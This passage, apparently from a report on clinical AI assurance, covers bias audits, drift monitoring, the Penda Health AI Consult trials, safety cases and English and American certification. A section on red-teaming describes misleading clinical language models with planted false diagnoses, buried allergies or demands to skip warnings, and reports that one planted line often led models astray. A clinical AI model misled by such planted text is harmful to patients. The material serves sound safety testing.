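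New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm. They told Optum to stop using it or provide evidence against the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. When the study came out, UnitedHealth had said in a statement that the researchers had confirmed the model was highly predictive of cost, and that doctors' knowledge of their patients was meant to matter most in choosing whom to enroll. The first point is true but doesn't answer the criticism. The second is hard to reconcile with the hospital's records, in which only 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black even though doctors had been able to add people.

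An industry analyst, Cynthia Burghard, objected that the study covered one medical centre and asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital had used it. The numbers may well differ elsewhere, but the fault could recur wherever a program used cost to measure need, which was standard practice in the industry. The researchers also showed that developers could reduce the bias, and Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* reports that predicting more than future cost reduced it by 84% in one example.

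A hospital may need far fewer than 50,000 patients to find such a fault. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a measure called AEquity on the same problem, using a sample of 1,024 patients balanced by race. It reports that this sample was enough to identify which of three outcomes (chronic conditions, avoidable costs or total costs) would produce the least bias. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and an auditor with only cost data would have had no better outcome to compare.

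### Trying to make a language model fail

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail, whereas matched pairs and outcome data show how it handles ordinary cases. For a clinical language model, they might first list the harms that matter most, such as a dangerous dose or a missed emergency. They then write questions meant to cause them, for example by burying an allergy in a long note, stating a false diagnosis with confidence or insisting that the model skip its warnings. Clinicians judge the answers, and testers try variations of the questions that produced errors to find out how widely each fault extends.

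In a simple test of this kind, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) found that one planted line usually led three leading models to a wrong answer. The result doesn't show how often the models would mislead a doctor, because most records don't contain such a line. To work that out, a hospital would also need to estimate how often mistaken diagnoses appear in its own notes.

Testers with access to the model can automate the search. Casper and colleagues explain that this often finds text that looks like gibberish to people but makes a model misbehave, whereas testers who can only query the model tend to find attacks in normal language. Misleading text in normal language is probably the greater concern in a clinic, since a tired doctor is much more likely to copy forward an old misdiagnosis than to type gibberish. Gibberish matters if someone might tamper with the records.

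Developers can train a model on the questions that made it fail, but this may fix only its answers to those questions, so auditors should retest with new ones. Developers also do much of the testing themselves. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues cite Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 model as an example of testing in high-risk scenarios. Such testing is useful, but it isn't an audit. They also cite a review of more than 760 evaluations of language models in health care, which found that researchers had concentrated on accuracy and paid too little attention to safety.

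### Why manufacturers restrict access

Manufacturers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets. People could also misuse a leaked model. While lobbying the European Union over its AI law in 2021, Google argued instead that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but it is at least partly right for many clinical tools. The Michigan team didn't need Epic's code to count the sepsis cases that its model missed. To explain the bias in the cost-for-need study, however, the researchers had to know what the algorithm was predicting, which they could not have confirmed from inputs and outputs alone.

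Casper and colleagues propose several ways to give auditors more access without letting the model leave the company's control:

- Auditors send their programs to the company's servers, which run them on the model and return the results. Auditors can develop these programs on a mock version first.
- Auditors work on the company's premises in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in person, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
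- Auditors sign confidentiality agreements and face penalties if they break them, as financial auditors do.

None of these is a complete solution. Some results could let an auditor reconstruct the model, so Casper and colleagues suggest having someone settle disputes over individual requests. They also argue that auditors may pose less risk than employees, whom rival companies regularly recruit.

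Audits in health care must protect patients as well as trade secrets. Rickman had to keep the London records on a secure computer. Its limited memory is one reason the study left out longer notes. Rickman could not publish the records, but released the code with about 400 artificial notes, which produced similar results, so other researchers can check the method without seeing anyone's file.

### Who pays, who publishes and which version

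An auditor with secure access may still depend on the manufacturer. If the manufacturer chooses and pays the auditor, it can pick one who asks easy questions, and an auditor who wants more work has a reason to ask them. Certification bodies can face the same conflict of interest. American law imposes independence rules on financial auditors, and Casper and colleagues suggest that AI auditing could borrow from those rules. Alternatively, hospitals or a regulator could choose the auditor, and manufacturers could pay for audits through a common fund. A public investigator, such as the Ombudsman inquiring into home-care decisions in Australia, does not rely on the manufacturer for work.

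Contracts can also keep the findings secret. A confidentiality clause may be reasonable when it protects a model's weights, but the same clause could prevent an auditor from publishing the number of patients the model missed. Hospitals could then see only the favourable audits. A better contract would protect the technical details and guarantee publication of the results. Casper and colleagues add that readers can't interpret an audit unless they know what access the auditors had and which methods they used. Readers would also need to know who paid for the audit and which version of the model they tested.

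The version matters because an audit can be out of date by the time it appears. Epic had already begun to replace its first sepsis model when the Michigan team published. The newest models Rickman tested were from 2024, and a council buying a summarising tool today would probably get a different model. Even a model that hasn't changed can become less accurate. Gyorgy Simon, who helps run the University of Minnesota's clinical AI programme, told STAT that treatments and populations change, so a model that worked perfectly two years ago may not work perfectly today for a particular patient.

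## Monitoring after deployment

Monitoring means measuring a system's inputs, outputs and effects repeatedly while it is in use. Its main purpose is to find drift, a change over time in patients, data or practice that alters the system's performance.

A tool can perform poorly after deployment without having drifted. Conteh and colleagues cite one that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with an AUROC above 0.95 on public data but only about 0.70 in live use. The live figure stayed between 0.66 and 0.74 over 19 weeks, so the tool had never worked well on the wards. A silent trial could have revealed this before any doctor saw a result.

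### What can change

A model's inputs can change after a hospital opens a geriatric ward or buys a new laboratory analyser, so that it receives records unlike those it was validated on. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) call this covariate shift, provided that patients with the same record still face the same risk. A hospital can detect the shift without knowing patients' outcomes, by comparing this month's records with last year's. The shift may be harmless, since the model may work just as well on the new records.

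The condition can also become more or less common, as flu does with the seasons, which is called label shift. In the earlier example of two hospitals, 47% of alarms were correct where a tenth of patients had the condition, and 14% were correct where a fiftieth did. A single hospital could see the same drop between winter and summer.

Concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. Suppose doctors used to order a lactate test only when a patient worried them, and a new guideline tells them to order it for everyone with a fever. An order is now a much weaker sign of danger, but the model still raises its risk estimate by the same amount. If *x* is the patient's record and *y* the outcome, concept drift changes only P(*y* | *x*), while covariate shift changes only P(*x*). Real events can change both, as the lactate guideline would by also changing how many records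 contain the test.

Those definitions leave out the users. A model's outputs can stay accurate while nurses stop answering its alerts or doctors start accepting its advice without reading it. Hospitals would miss both changes if they measured only accuracy, so they also have to record what people do with the outputs.

### When a working alert looks inaccurate

An alert that leads to successful treatment prevents the event it predicted, and the record then shows a false alarm. Take the first of those two hospitals again, with 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would deteriorate without extra care. The alarm flags 80 of them and 90 others. Suppose that staff who respond to the alarm prevent half of the deteriorations it predicts:

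| | Nobody responds | Staff prevent half |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged patients who don't | 90 | 130 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Share of alarms that look correct | 47% | 24% |
| Share of deteriorations flagged | 80% | 67% |

The software is the same in both columns, and 40 patients are better off in the second. Someone who read only the last two rows might switch it off. If staff prevented every deterioration that the alarm predicted, all 170 alarms would look false, and the only recorded deteriorations would be the 20 it missed. The alarm would appear much more accurate in a hospital where staff ignored it.

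Retraining on the new records can build the mistake into the next version, so that the model predicts good outcomes for patients with dangerous readings, when earlier patients did well because a nurse came. For sepsis, alerts can also make a model look better than it is, as described earlier. Accuracy alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

A hospital can partly address this problem. It can track all deteriorations, flagged or not. In the example these fall from 100 to 60, though a new staffing rota could produce the same fall. It can also ask clinicians to review the record up to the time of the alert, without seeing the outcome, and judge whether the patient was in danger. The cleanest method is to hide the alerts for a random share of patients or clinicians, but a hospital that already believes its alarm saves lives will find that hard to justify.

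### A scheme for one ward alarm

To monitor such an alarm, a hospital would first have to decide what to log. Each entry needs the time, the inputs, the output, the model version, whether anyone opened the alert, and what they did next. The log should also show when the model was supposed to run but didn't, because a system that has stopped working produces no errors to count.

A clinician then has to label cases by deciding afterwards whether the output was right. This takes time, so the hospital can label only a sample. It should draw the sample at random and include patients whom the alarm did not flag, because otherwise it won't find the cases the alarm missed. Care homes have the same problem with sensors, since a fall that no sensor registers isn't logged. Cases that staff complain about are worth reading too, but the hospital can't calculate an error rate from them.

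The hospital should write down its thresholds for action before it sees any results. Some need no statistics, such as a broken data feed, a day without alerts, or one serious injury that the system may have caused. Others concern a rate, and for these there is little agreed practice to copy. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews and found that action thresholds and corrective responses were weakly standardised.

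Finally, somebody on every shift needs the authority to suspend the system, and the ward needs something to fall back on, such as NEWS. A committee that meets monthly can decide whether to keep a product but can't deal with a fault on a Saturday night. When the system is suspended, patients lose the correct alarms along with the false ones. If its performance is declining gradually, the hospital might instead change the alarm threshold or add a second check while it investigates.

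There is little evidence on how such schemes work in practice. A separate review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), found only 18 studies of clinical AI after development, and only some of these monitored a system in live use. Most of the live evidence came from rich countries, and radiology was overrepresented.

### How many cases it takes to notice

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals check their models manually and sporadically, and that patients may have come to harm by the time clinicians notice a decline in a model's performance. They cite an earlier review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The review counted manufacturers' plans, so the figure doesn't show how many tools hospitals were monitoring.

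One proposal is for hospitals to use statistical tests with stated error rates. Before collecting any data, the hospital decides how large a decline it will tolerate and what rates of false alarms and missed declines it will accept. It first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it tests whether the model has become less accurate, and then looks for the patients most affected.

The difficulty is the number of labelled cases. Suppose an alarm has been wrong in 5% of cases and the hospital wants to know if the rate rises to 8%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm (a one-sided test) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, which statisticians call 80% power. With *p*₀ as the old error rate and *p*₁ as the new one, the number of cases it needs is approximately

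*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The formula gives ((0.358 + 0.228) / 0.03)², or about 383 cases. In that many cases, the hospital would expect about 19 errors at the old rate and 31 at the new one, and it would act if it found 27 or more. If clinicians label 20 cases a week, this takes about 19 weeks. An alarm that handles 1,000 cases a week would make roughly 570 extra errors in that time.

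A hospital can detect a larger failure, such as a jump from 5% to 15%, much faster, after about 44 cases or just over two weeks. The main example is optimistic because it assumes the hospital knows the old rate exactly. If the hospital also has to estimate that rate from a sample, it needs about 830 cases from each period. A decline confined to one group of patients is even harder to detect. If a tenth of the labelled cases come from that group, detecting the main example's rise among them takes more than three and a half years.

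Checking more often raises the risk of false alarms. A hospital that ran a new test at the 5% significance level every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing had changed. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control false alarms across many tests, and to control charts, which add up small deviations over time.

Their case for stated error rates is convincing, mainly because the calculation shows how weak a casual check is. With 100 labelled cases, the same test would miss the rise to 8% more than half the time. It is therefore risky to "accept" that nothing has changed whenever a test finds no significant difference, as their scheme does, because a hospital with few labels would be reassured most easily. The order of the tests also needs care, because concept drift can leave the inputs looking normal. A hospital should keep labelling some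 cases even when a comparison of inputs finds no change.

### AI Consult at Penda Health

Dolin and colleagues deliberately leave out language models. Penda Health's clinics in Kenya have monitored the daily use of one such model, the AI Consult tool described earlier. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* describes how the tool sends the patient's record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever a clinician finishes a field, such as the notes, diagnosis or medicines, and moves on. The model, whose instructions include local guidelines and examples, returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge, but they can then leave the decision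 unchanged. An earlier version gave advice only on request. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often didn't act on correct feedback.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The tool ran silently for the others. The study covered almost 40,000 visits.

Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response in any category was red. At first it was 35% to 40% whether or not clinicians had the tool, so the alerts were changing very little. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found one reason. Simultaneous requests had slowed the system, and advice was arriving too late to use. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also coached clinicians and showed them how their own rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate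 fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

The share of visits whose first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, apparently because they had learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered them. It did not fall among clinicians who could not see the alerts. Without that comparison group, Penda might have concluded that the model was losing sensitivity.

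The "left in red" rate measures agreement with the model, not quality of care. Independent doctors found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the diagnosis was left in red, compared with 35% for yellow and 21% for green. The colours therefore gave some information about diagnostic errors, but the doctors found more than half of the red diagnoses acceptable. Colour was unrelated to errors in the choice of tests. A clinic that praises staff for low "left in red" rates may also be praising them for deferring to the model when their own judgement was right.

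To measure the effect on errors, 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March, when the coaching began, the results were:

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) |

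That is one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. The same figures imply that the doctors rating the visits found treatment errors in over half of those conducted without the tool, so they were marking strictly. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly more often than expected by chance. The doctors also judged written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than the care. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the doctors and supplied several co-authors.

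The results from patients' own reports were less clear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

A later trial measured patients' health more directly. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with the tool while the adjusted odds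 were lower, probably because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. The results are compatible with 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients or with one more.

The AI group's notes were again better, and the experts who read them were more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. So the documented care improved, but nobody has shown that this makes patients healthier. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda's existing quality checks left little to improve. Treatment failures were also rarer than they had expected, which made a modest benefit hard to detect.

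Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28% of cases. Given these ratings, clinicians seem more often to have followed the advice too little than too much. But a review of red alerts can't show how many errors the tool passed as green.

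Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. A few such rescues, or a few serious harms, could go unnoticed in a trial of this size. The trial recorded 33 deaths and hospital admissions, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. Penda records about 400,000 visits a year, so its routine monitoring could reach that number in months, but it would need a continuing comparison group to show what the tool had contributed.

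### What American hospitals monitor

Conteh and colleagues report that only 58.1% of American hospitals monitored their models after implementation in 2024. The figure comes from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the American Hospital Association's survey of hospital information technology. About three quarters of hospitals used machine learning in their record systems, and the 58.1% appears to refer only to those hospitals. If so, about 44% of all hospitals both used such models and monitored them.

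| Share of hospitals using machine learning that reported | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Checking for bias | 45% | 56.9% |
| Monitoring after implementation | – | 58.1% |

These figures are probably too high. A hospital's chief information officer usually fills in the survey, and a "yes" doesn't show how often anyone checked or whether they would have noticed a rise from 5% to 8%. Smaller and rural hospitals were less likely to respond, although Huang and colleagues weighted the answers to compensate. Conteh and colleagues add that most of the hospitals that did monitor lacked continuous drift detection, but this claim needs firmer support because the survey results Huang and colleagues describe concern accuracy, bias and monitoring in general.

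The review's claim that 61% of hospitals assessed accuracy but not bias also needs correcting. According to the trade news site MedTech Dive, 61% of hospitals that used predictive models had evaluated them. Some of these hospitals must also have checked for bias, since the review itself gives a figure of 44% for local bias checks.

Between 70% and 80% of hospitals in the survey had models built by the company that sold them their record system. The share that didn't know who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. This may be the survey's most worrying result, because those hospitals would not know whom to ask when a model changed.

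### Planned changes and silent ones

Drift is a reason to update a model, but an update creates a version that nobody has tested in the hospital. The FDA deals with this through predetermined change control plans, which manufacturers can submit when they apply to sell an AI device. A plan states which changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test each one and what risks they might bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, it might retrain a sepsis alarm every year and release the new version only if it performs better than the old one on an agreed set of cases.

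This is better than freezing a model while its accuracy declines, or requiring a full application for every repair. But the tests in the plan are the manufacturer's own, and an update that improves average performance can still make the alarm worse at a particular hospital. A threshold that suited a ward before the update may no longer suit it. Conteh and colleagues describe the plans as still in early implementation. The plans also cover only devices, so decision support that is exempt from FDA oversight can change without a plan.

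If the supplier doesn't announce an update, the hospital's monitoring can fail even when the hospital does everything right. Suppose the hospital in the sample-size example collects its 383 cases over 19 weeks, and the supplier installs a worse version after week 14. The first 280 cases contain about 14 errors, at the old rate of 5%, and the last 103 contain about eight, at the new rate of 8%. The total of 22 is below the 27 that would trigger action, so the hospital will probably conclude that the model is still performing acceptably. If the supplier updates the model every three months, the hospital will never collect enough cases from any one version.

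Language models are especially prone to changing after deployment, because clinics often reach them through another company's servers. Penda designed AI Consult to make swapping models easy. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their results are tied to a specific version, the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but their trial started on 22 April. Readers can't tell whether the model changed during the trial or the label is imprecise.

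A contract can partly protect a hospital by requiring notice before each update, a version number with every output and the option to stay on the old version for a while. The hospital can also check for changes by storing 50 old cases and running them through the system every night. If a sepsis model gives a different score for the same record, something has changed, and the hospital can detect this without labeling any cases. A language model's answers may vary from run to run, so the hospital would have to compare several answers to each case. This test can't show whether the new version is worse, so to find that out the hospital has to restart its count of 383 cases from zero.

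## Safety cases and certification

A hospital that has run a silent trial, commissioned an audit and set up monitoring still has to decide whether a system is safe enough to use. A safety case is a document that sets out the argument for that decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a common definition, "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which has to show that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. According to *Safety cases for digital health innovations* (Sujan and Habli, 2021), the British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. The offshore oil and rail industries followed after their own disasters in the late 1980s.

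### Building the argument

A safety case starts with a top claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) suggests claiming that the system will achieve its intended outcomes, within a defined scope, without introducing unacceptable risks. For an imaginary ward alarm, the claim might be that version 3 of the software, at its current threshold, is acceptably safe as a prompt for nurses to examine adults on two medical wards. That claim does not cover children, other wards or version 4.

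The author then lists the hazards, meaning the ways in which the system could contribute to harm. Each hazard needs a control, evidence that the control works and a note of any remaining doubt:

| Hazard | Control | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm misses a patient, and staff take its silence as reassurance | Nurses keep checking every patient's vital signs | The alarm caught 80 of 100 deteriorations in a silent trial; nurses completed 95% of their checks | Nurses may skip checks once they are used to the alarm |
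| The data feed stops | The screen shows a warning after 30 minutes without new scores | Engineers cut the feed ten times, and the warning appeared each time | A feed that keeps sending old results might not trigger the warning |
| False alarms wear staff down | The hospital sets a threshold that limits alarms per shift | The hospital counted alarms during the silent trial | The number may rise in winter |
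| An update changes the scores | The contract requires notice, and the hospital reruns stored cases every night | The test detected a deliberate change | The stored cases may not include the patients affected |

The hospital argues that a miss rate of 20% is acceptable because nurses still check everyone, so the patients whom the alarm misses are no worse off than before. This would stop being true if nurses began to skip checks, so the hospital has to keep counting the checks and revise the safety case if the number falls.

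A test report would give the 80% figure without explaining why the misses are tolerable. A certificate records a judgement that a product or organisation met certain requirements on a certain date, usually without the reasoning. Sujan and Habli compare a safety case to the discussion section of a research paper, which explains what the results support and where they fall short. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* contrasts a safety case with compliance, where people assume that a technology is safe because its makers followed technical standards. Such standards work well for familiar equipment, but they reflect past experience and go out of date quickly when the technology changes.

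Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. British industries that use safety cases usually have to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", so they must consider every reasonable precaution, even if no standard mentions it. Sujan and Habli point out that health care has no agreed version of this principle. The hospital with the ward alarm would have to decide for itself whether missing 20 patients in 100 is acceptable.

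### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, built by researchers at Imperial College London, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the researchers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston, divided into four-hour blocks. For each block, the program assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests a dose of each treatment. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward. It earned a reward if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty if the patient had died.

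Doctors still disagree about how to balance the two treatments, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, so there was no list of correct doses to test the program against. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, looked instead for doses that were obviously dangerous. They drew on expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazards, covering too little and too much of each treatment:

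| Hazard | Patient's readings (mm Hg) | Dose counted as unsafe | How often doctors gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure left untreated | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 54% of 29,089 decisions |
| Blood pressure pushed too high | Blood pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 micrograms of vasopressor per kg a minute | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| Fluid withheld from a patient likely to need it | Blood pressure 55 or less, venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 54% of 661 |
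| Fluid overload | Blood pressure 75 or more, venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid already retained | More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | 37% of 9,409 |

Blood pressure here means the average pressure in the arteries. Venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a poor guide to whether a patient has enough fluid, but it was the best one in the data. Since doctors have no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, the researchers repeated the comparison over a range of cut-offs. For three of the hazards, the AI Clinician recommended unsafe doses less often than doctors had given them. For the rare case of withheld fluid, the difference was not statistically significant.

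Festor and colleagues then retrained the program with a penalty of 30 points for every unsafe decision, a figure they found by trial and error. Across all four hazards, doctors had made 21,489 unsafe decisions out of 984,269 (2.2%). The original program made 20,079 unsafe recommendations and the retrained one made 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors. The retrained program suggested low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly because it was penalized for leaving low blood pressure untreated.

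The study shows that developers can define a hazard, measure it and change the model in response. But the retrained program still recommended almost 19,000 doses that its developers had defined as unsafe, because a penalty discourages a dose without forbidding it. A separate rule could have blocked all of these doses, but it would also have blocked them for the few patients who needed them.

The comparison with doctors is weaker than it looks because it counts a doctor's sound exception to the rule as a mistake and credits the program for following the rule. Nearly three quarters of the doctors' unsafe decisions left low blood pressure untreated. The patients concerned tended to be less ill in other respects, so their doctors may have tolerated the low pressure on purpose. The researchers tried to exclude patients at the end of life but expect that some remained. They also note that certain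 patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure.

The study also did not establish that patients would do better. The researchers counted unsafe doses in the same records they had used for training, so the result isn't validation in the sense used earlier. They also estimated the value of each strategy on the program's own reward scale, which gave 99.5 for the original program, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. These estimates come from patients whom doctors treated, and the gap is so wide that it could reflect a flaw in the method as easily as a better program. Festor and colleagues left out other known hazards, such as giving fluid to patients with heart failure, and did not test the program at the bedside. They describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient. A more recent review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance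 and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, still found mostly retrospective evidence for such AI-based treatment.

A full safety case for the AI Clinician would probably list the doctor as a control, since the doctor can refuse a bad dose. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would refuse unsafe advice. It put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw four safe and two unsafe recommendations, all invented by the researchers. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's summary gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion. The doctors did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor any more when the advice was unsafe than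 when it was safe.

A safety case could combine the two studies. If 1.9% of recommendations are unsafe and doctors let 17% of those through, about three recommendations in every 1,000 would lead to an unsafe dose (0.019 × 0.17 ≈ 0.003). The safety case would also have to include the reasons to doubt that figure. The invented doses were extreme, and the doctors knew that nobody had tested the tool on live patients. They were also under no time pressure, and doctors might well let more through on a busy night.

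### DCB0129 and DCB0160

England formally requires safety cases for health software. The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to care providers, including those in social care. Each organisation has to keep a hazard log, write a safety case report and appoint a clinical safety officer. Under NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, the log should cover every hazard from discovery through assessment and control to monitoring, and record each change. The clinical safety officer must be a registered health or care professional, such as a doctor or social worker. The officer reviews the risks and signs off the system before anyone uses it in care.

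A manufacturer can use the same safety case for all its customers, but every care provider has to write its own for the place where it will use the product. That division suits AI well, given how much the performance of Epic's sepsis model varied between hospitals.

The current versions of the clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018. NHS England calls them mandatory, but its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that care organisations only have to "have regard to" them, a weaker duty than compliance. Changes in the law in 2025 and 2026 allow for revised versions that would bind both care providers and IT suppliers. NHS England held a public consultation on the revision from 29 June to 11 September 2026. Its focus groups had identified AI as a gap in the standards, and in the consultation NHS England asked whether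 the guidance should extend to AI-enabled technology.

Many organisations don't meet the existing standards. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of freedom-of-information requests sent to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Of the products with data, 17.3% had both safety cases and about 70% had neither. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, including one with 50 products, so compliance is possible. Another organisation said it didn't request the manufacturer's documents because suppliers should provide them by default. These figures cover all kinds of digital products, and a missing document doesn't prove that a product is dangerous.

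A coding fault in one supplier's version of QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease, produced wrong scores from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. Doctors who saw a plausible score had no reason to report anything, so years without complaints were weak evidence of safety. Oskrochi and colleagues cite this case in response to a council of clinical safety officers, which had argued that old systems that have run for years without trouble are probably less risky.

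Having a safety case is only modest evidence that a system is safe. Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of the documents, but they know of some that organisations copied from a template or another hospital. Clinical safety officers typically receive 9 to 12 hours of training. NHS England examines some suppliers' documents before it authorises a release, but nobody monitors compliance nationally.

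### Guidance and certification in the United States

The Joint Commission accredits American hospitals, and many rely on its accreditation to bill the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid. Its advice on AI therefore carries weight even when it is voluntary. In June 2025, it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians (Joint Commission, 2025).

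The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued guidance on 17 September 2025 with seven elements of responsible AI use, according to Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance* (2025). Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, describe it as non-binding and list governance, privacy, data security, safety event reporting, and risk and bias assessment among its themes. The guidance also recommends local validation and monitoring. Glenn Cohen told the Harvard Gazette that it takes a strong position on patients' rights because it calls for hospitals to notify patients, where appropriate, when AI directly affects their care.

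A voluntary certification followed in June 2026. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* describes it as a way to recognise hospitals and health systems that can demonstrate governance, safeguards and monitoring. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman points out that the certification does not evaluate individual AI products, so a certified hospital could have an excellent AI committee and still use a poor sepsis alarm. A good committee ought to discover the problem eventually, but a nurse can't tell from the certificate whether it has.

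Cohen generally likes the guidance but thinks many hospital systems could not afford to follow it properly. They would have to decide whether to use AI at all. Patients in poorer areas might then go without tools that developers trained partly on those patients' records, even though such tools could help most where specialists are scarce.

He also objects to the duplication. If 20 small hospitals each spent $300,000 vetting the same algorithm, they would spend $6 million in total, much of it on the same questions. The assurance laboratories mentioned earlier, which the Trump administration dislikes, would have answered those questions once.

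The main risk of industry-backed laboratories is that companies could influence how their own products are judged. CHAI has nearly 3,000 member organisations, including health systems, patient groups, established technology companies and start-ups. Companies know a great deal about how their products fail, and excluding them would waste that knowledge. But companies that help write the tests may favour ones that their products already pass or that smaller rivals can't afford. Independent funding and published results would help prevent this.

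Even an independent laboratory could not find out whether nurses on a particular ward answer the alarm. The English standards suggest a sensible division of the work. A laboratory could examine the manufacturer's safety case once for all hospitals, and each hospital could then concentrate on its own data feed, threshold and staff. Small hospitals would still have to pay for that local work.

### Arguments against safety cases

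The people who write a safety case usually want to use or sell the system, so they tend to look for evidence that the system is safe. Sujan and Habli cite the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. An independent review found serious weaknesses in the aircraft's safety case and a culture that had reduced safety to ticking boxes.

The best remedy is to have someone else try to refute the safety case. A reviewer of the ward alarm could ask how many checks nurses completed on the worst night, instead of accepting the 95% average. The clinical safety officer can't fully do this while working for the organisation that wants the product. Oskrochi and colleagues note that these officers often have to challenge senior managers during a purchase or under a development deadline, which takes confidence and experience.

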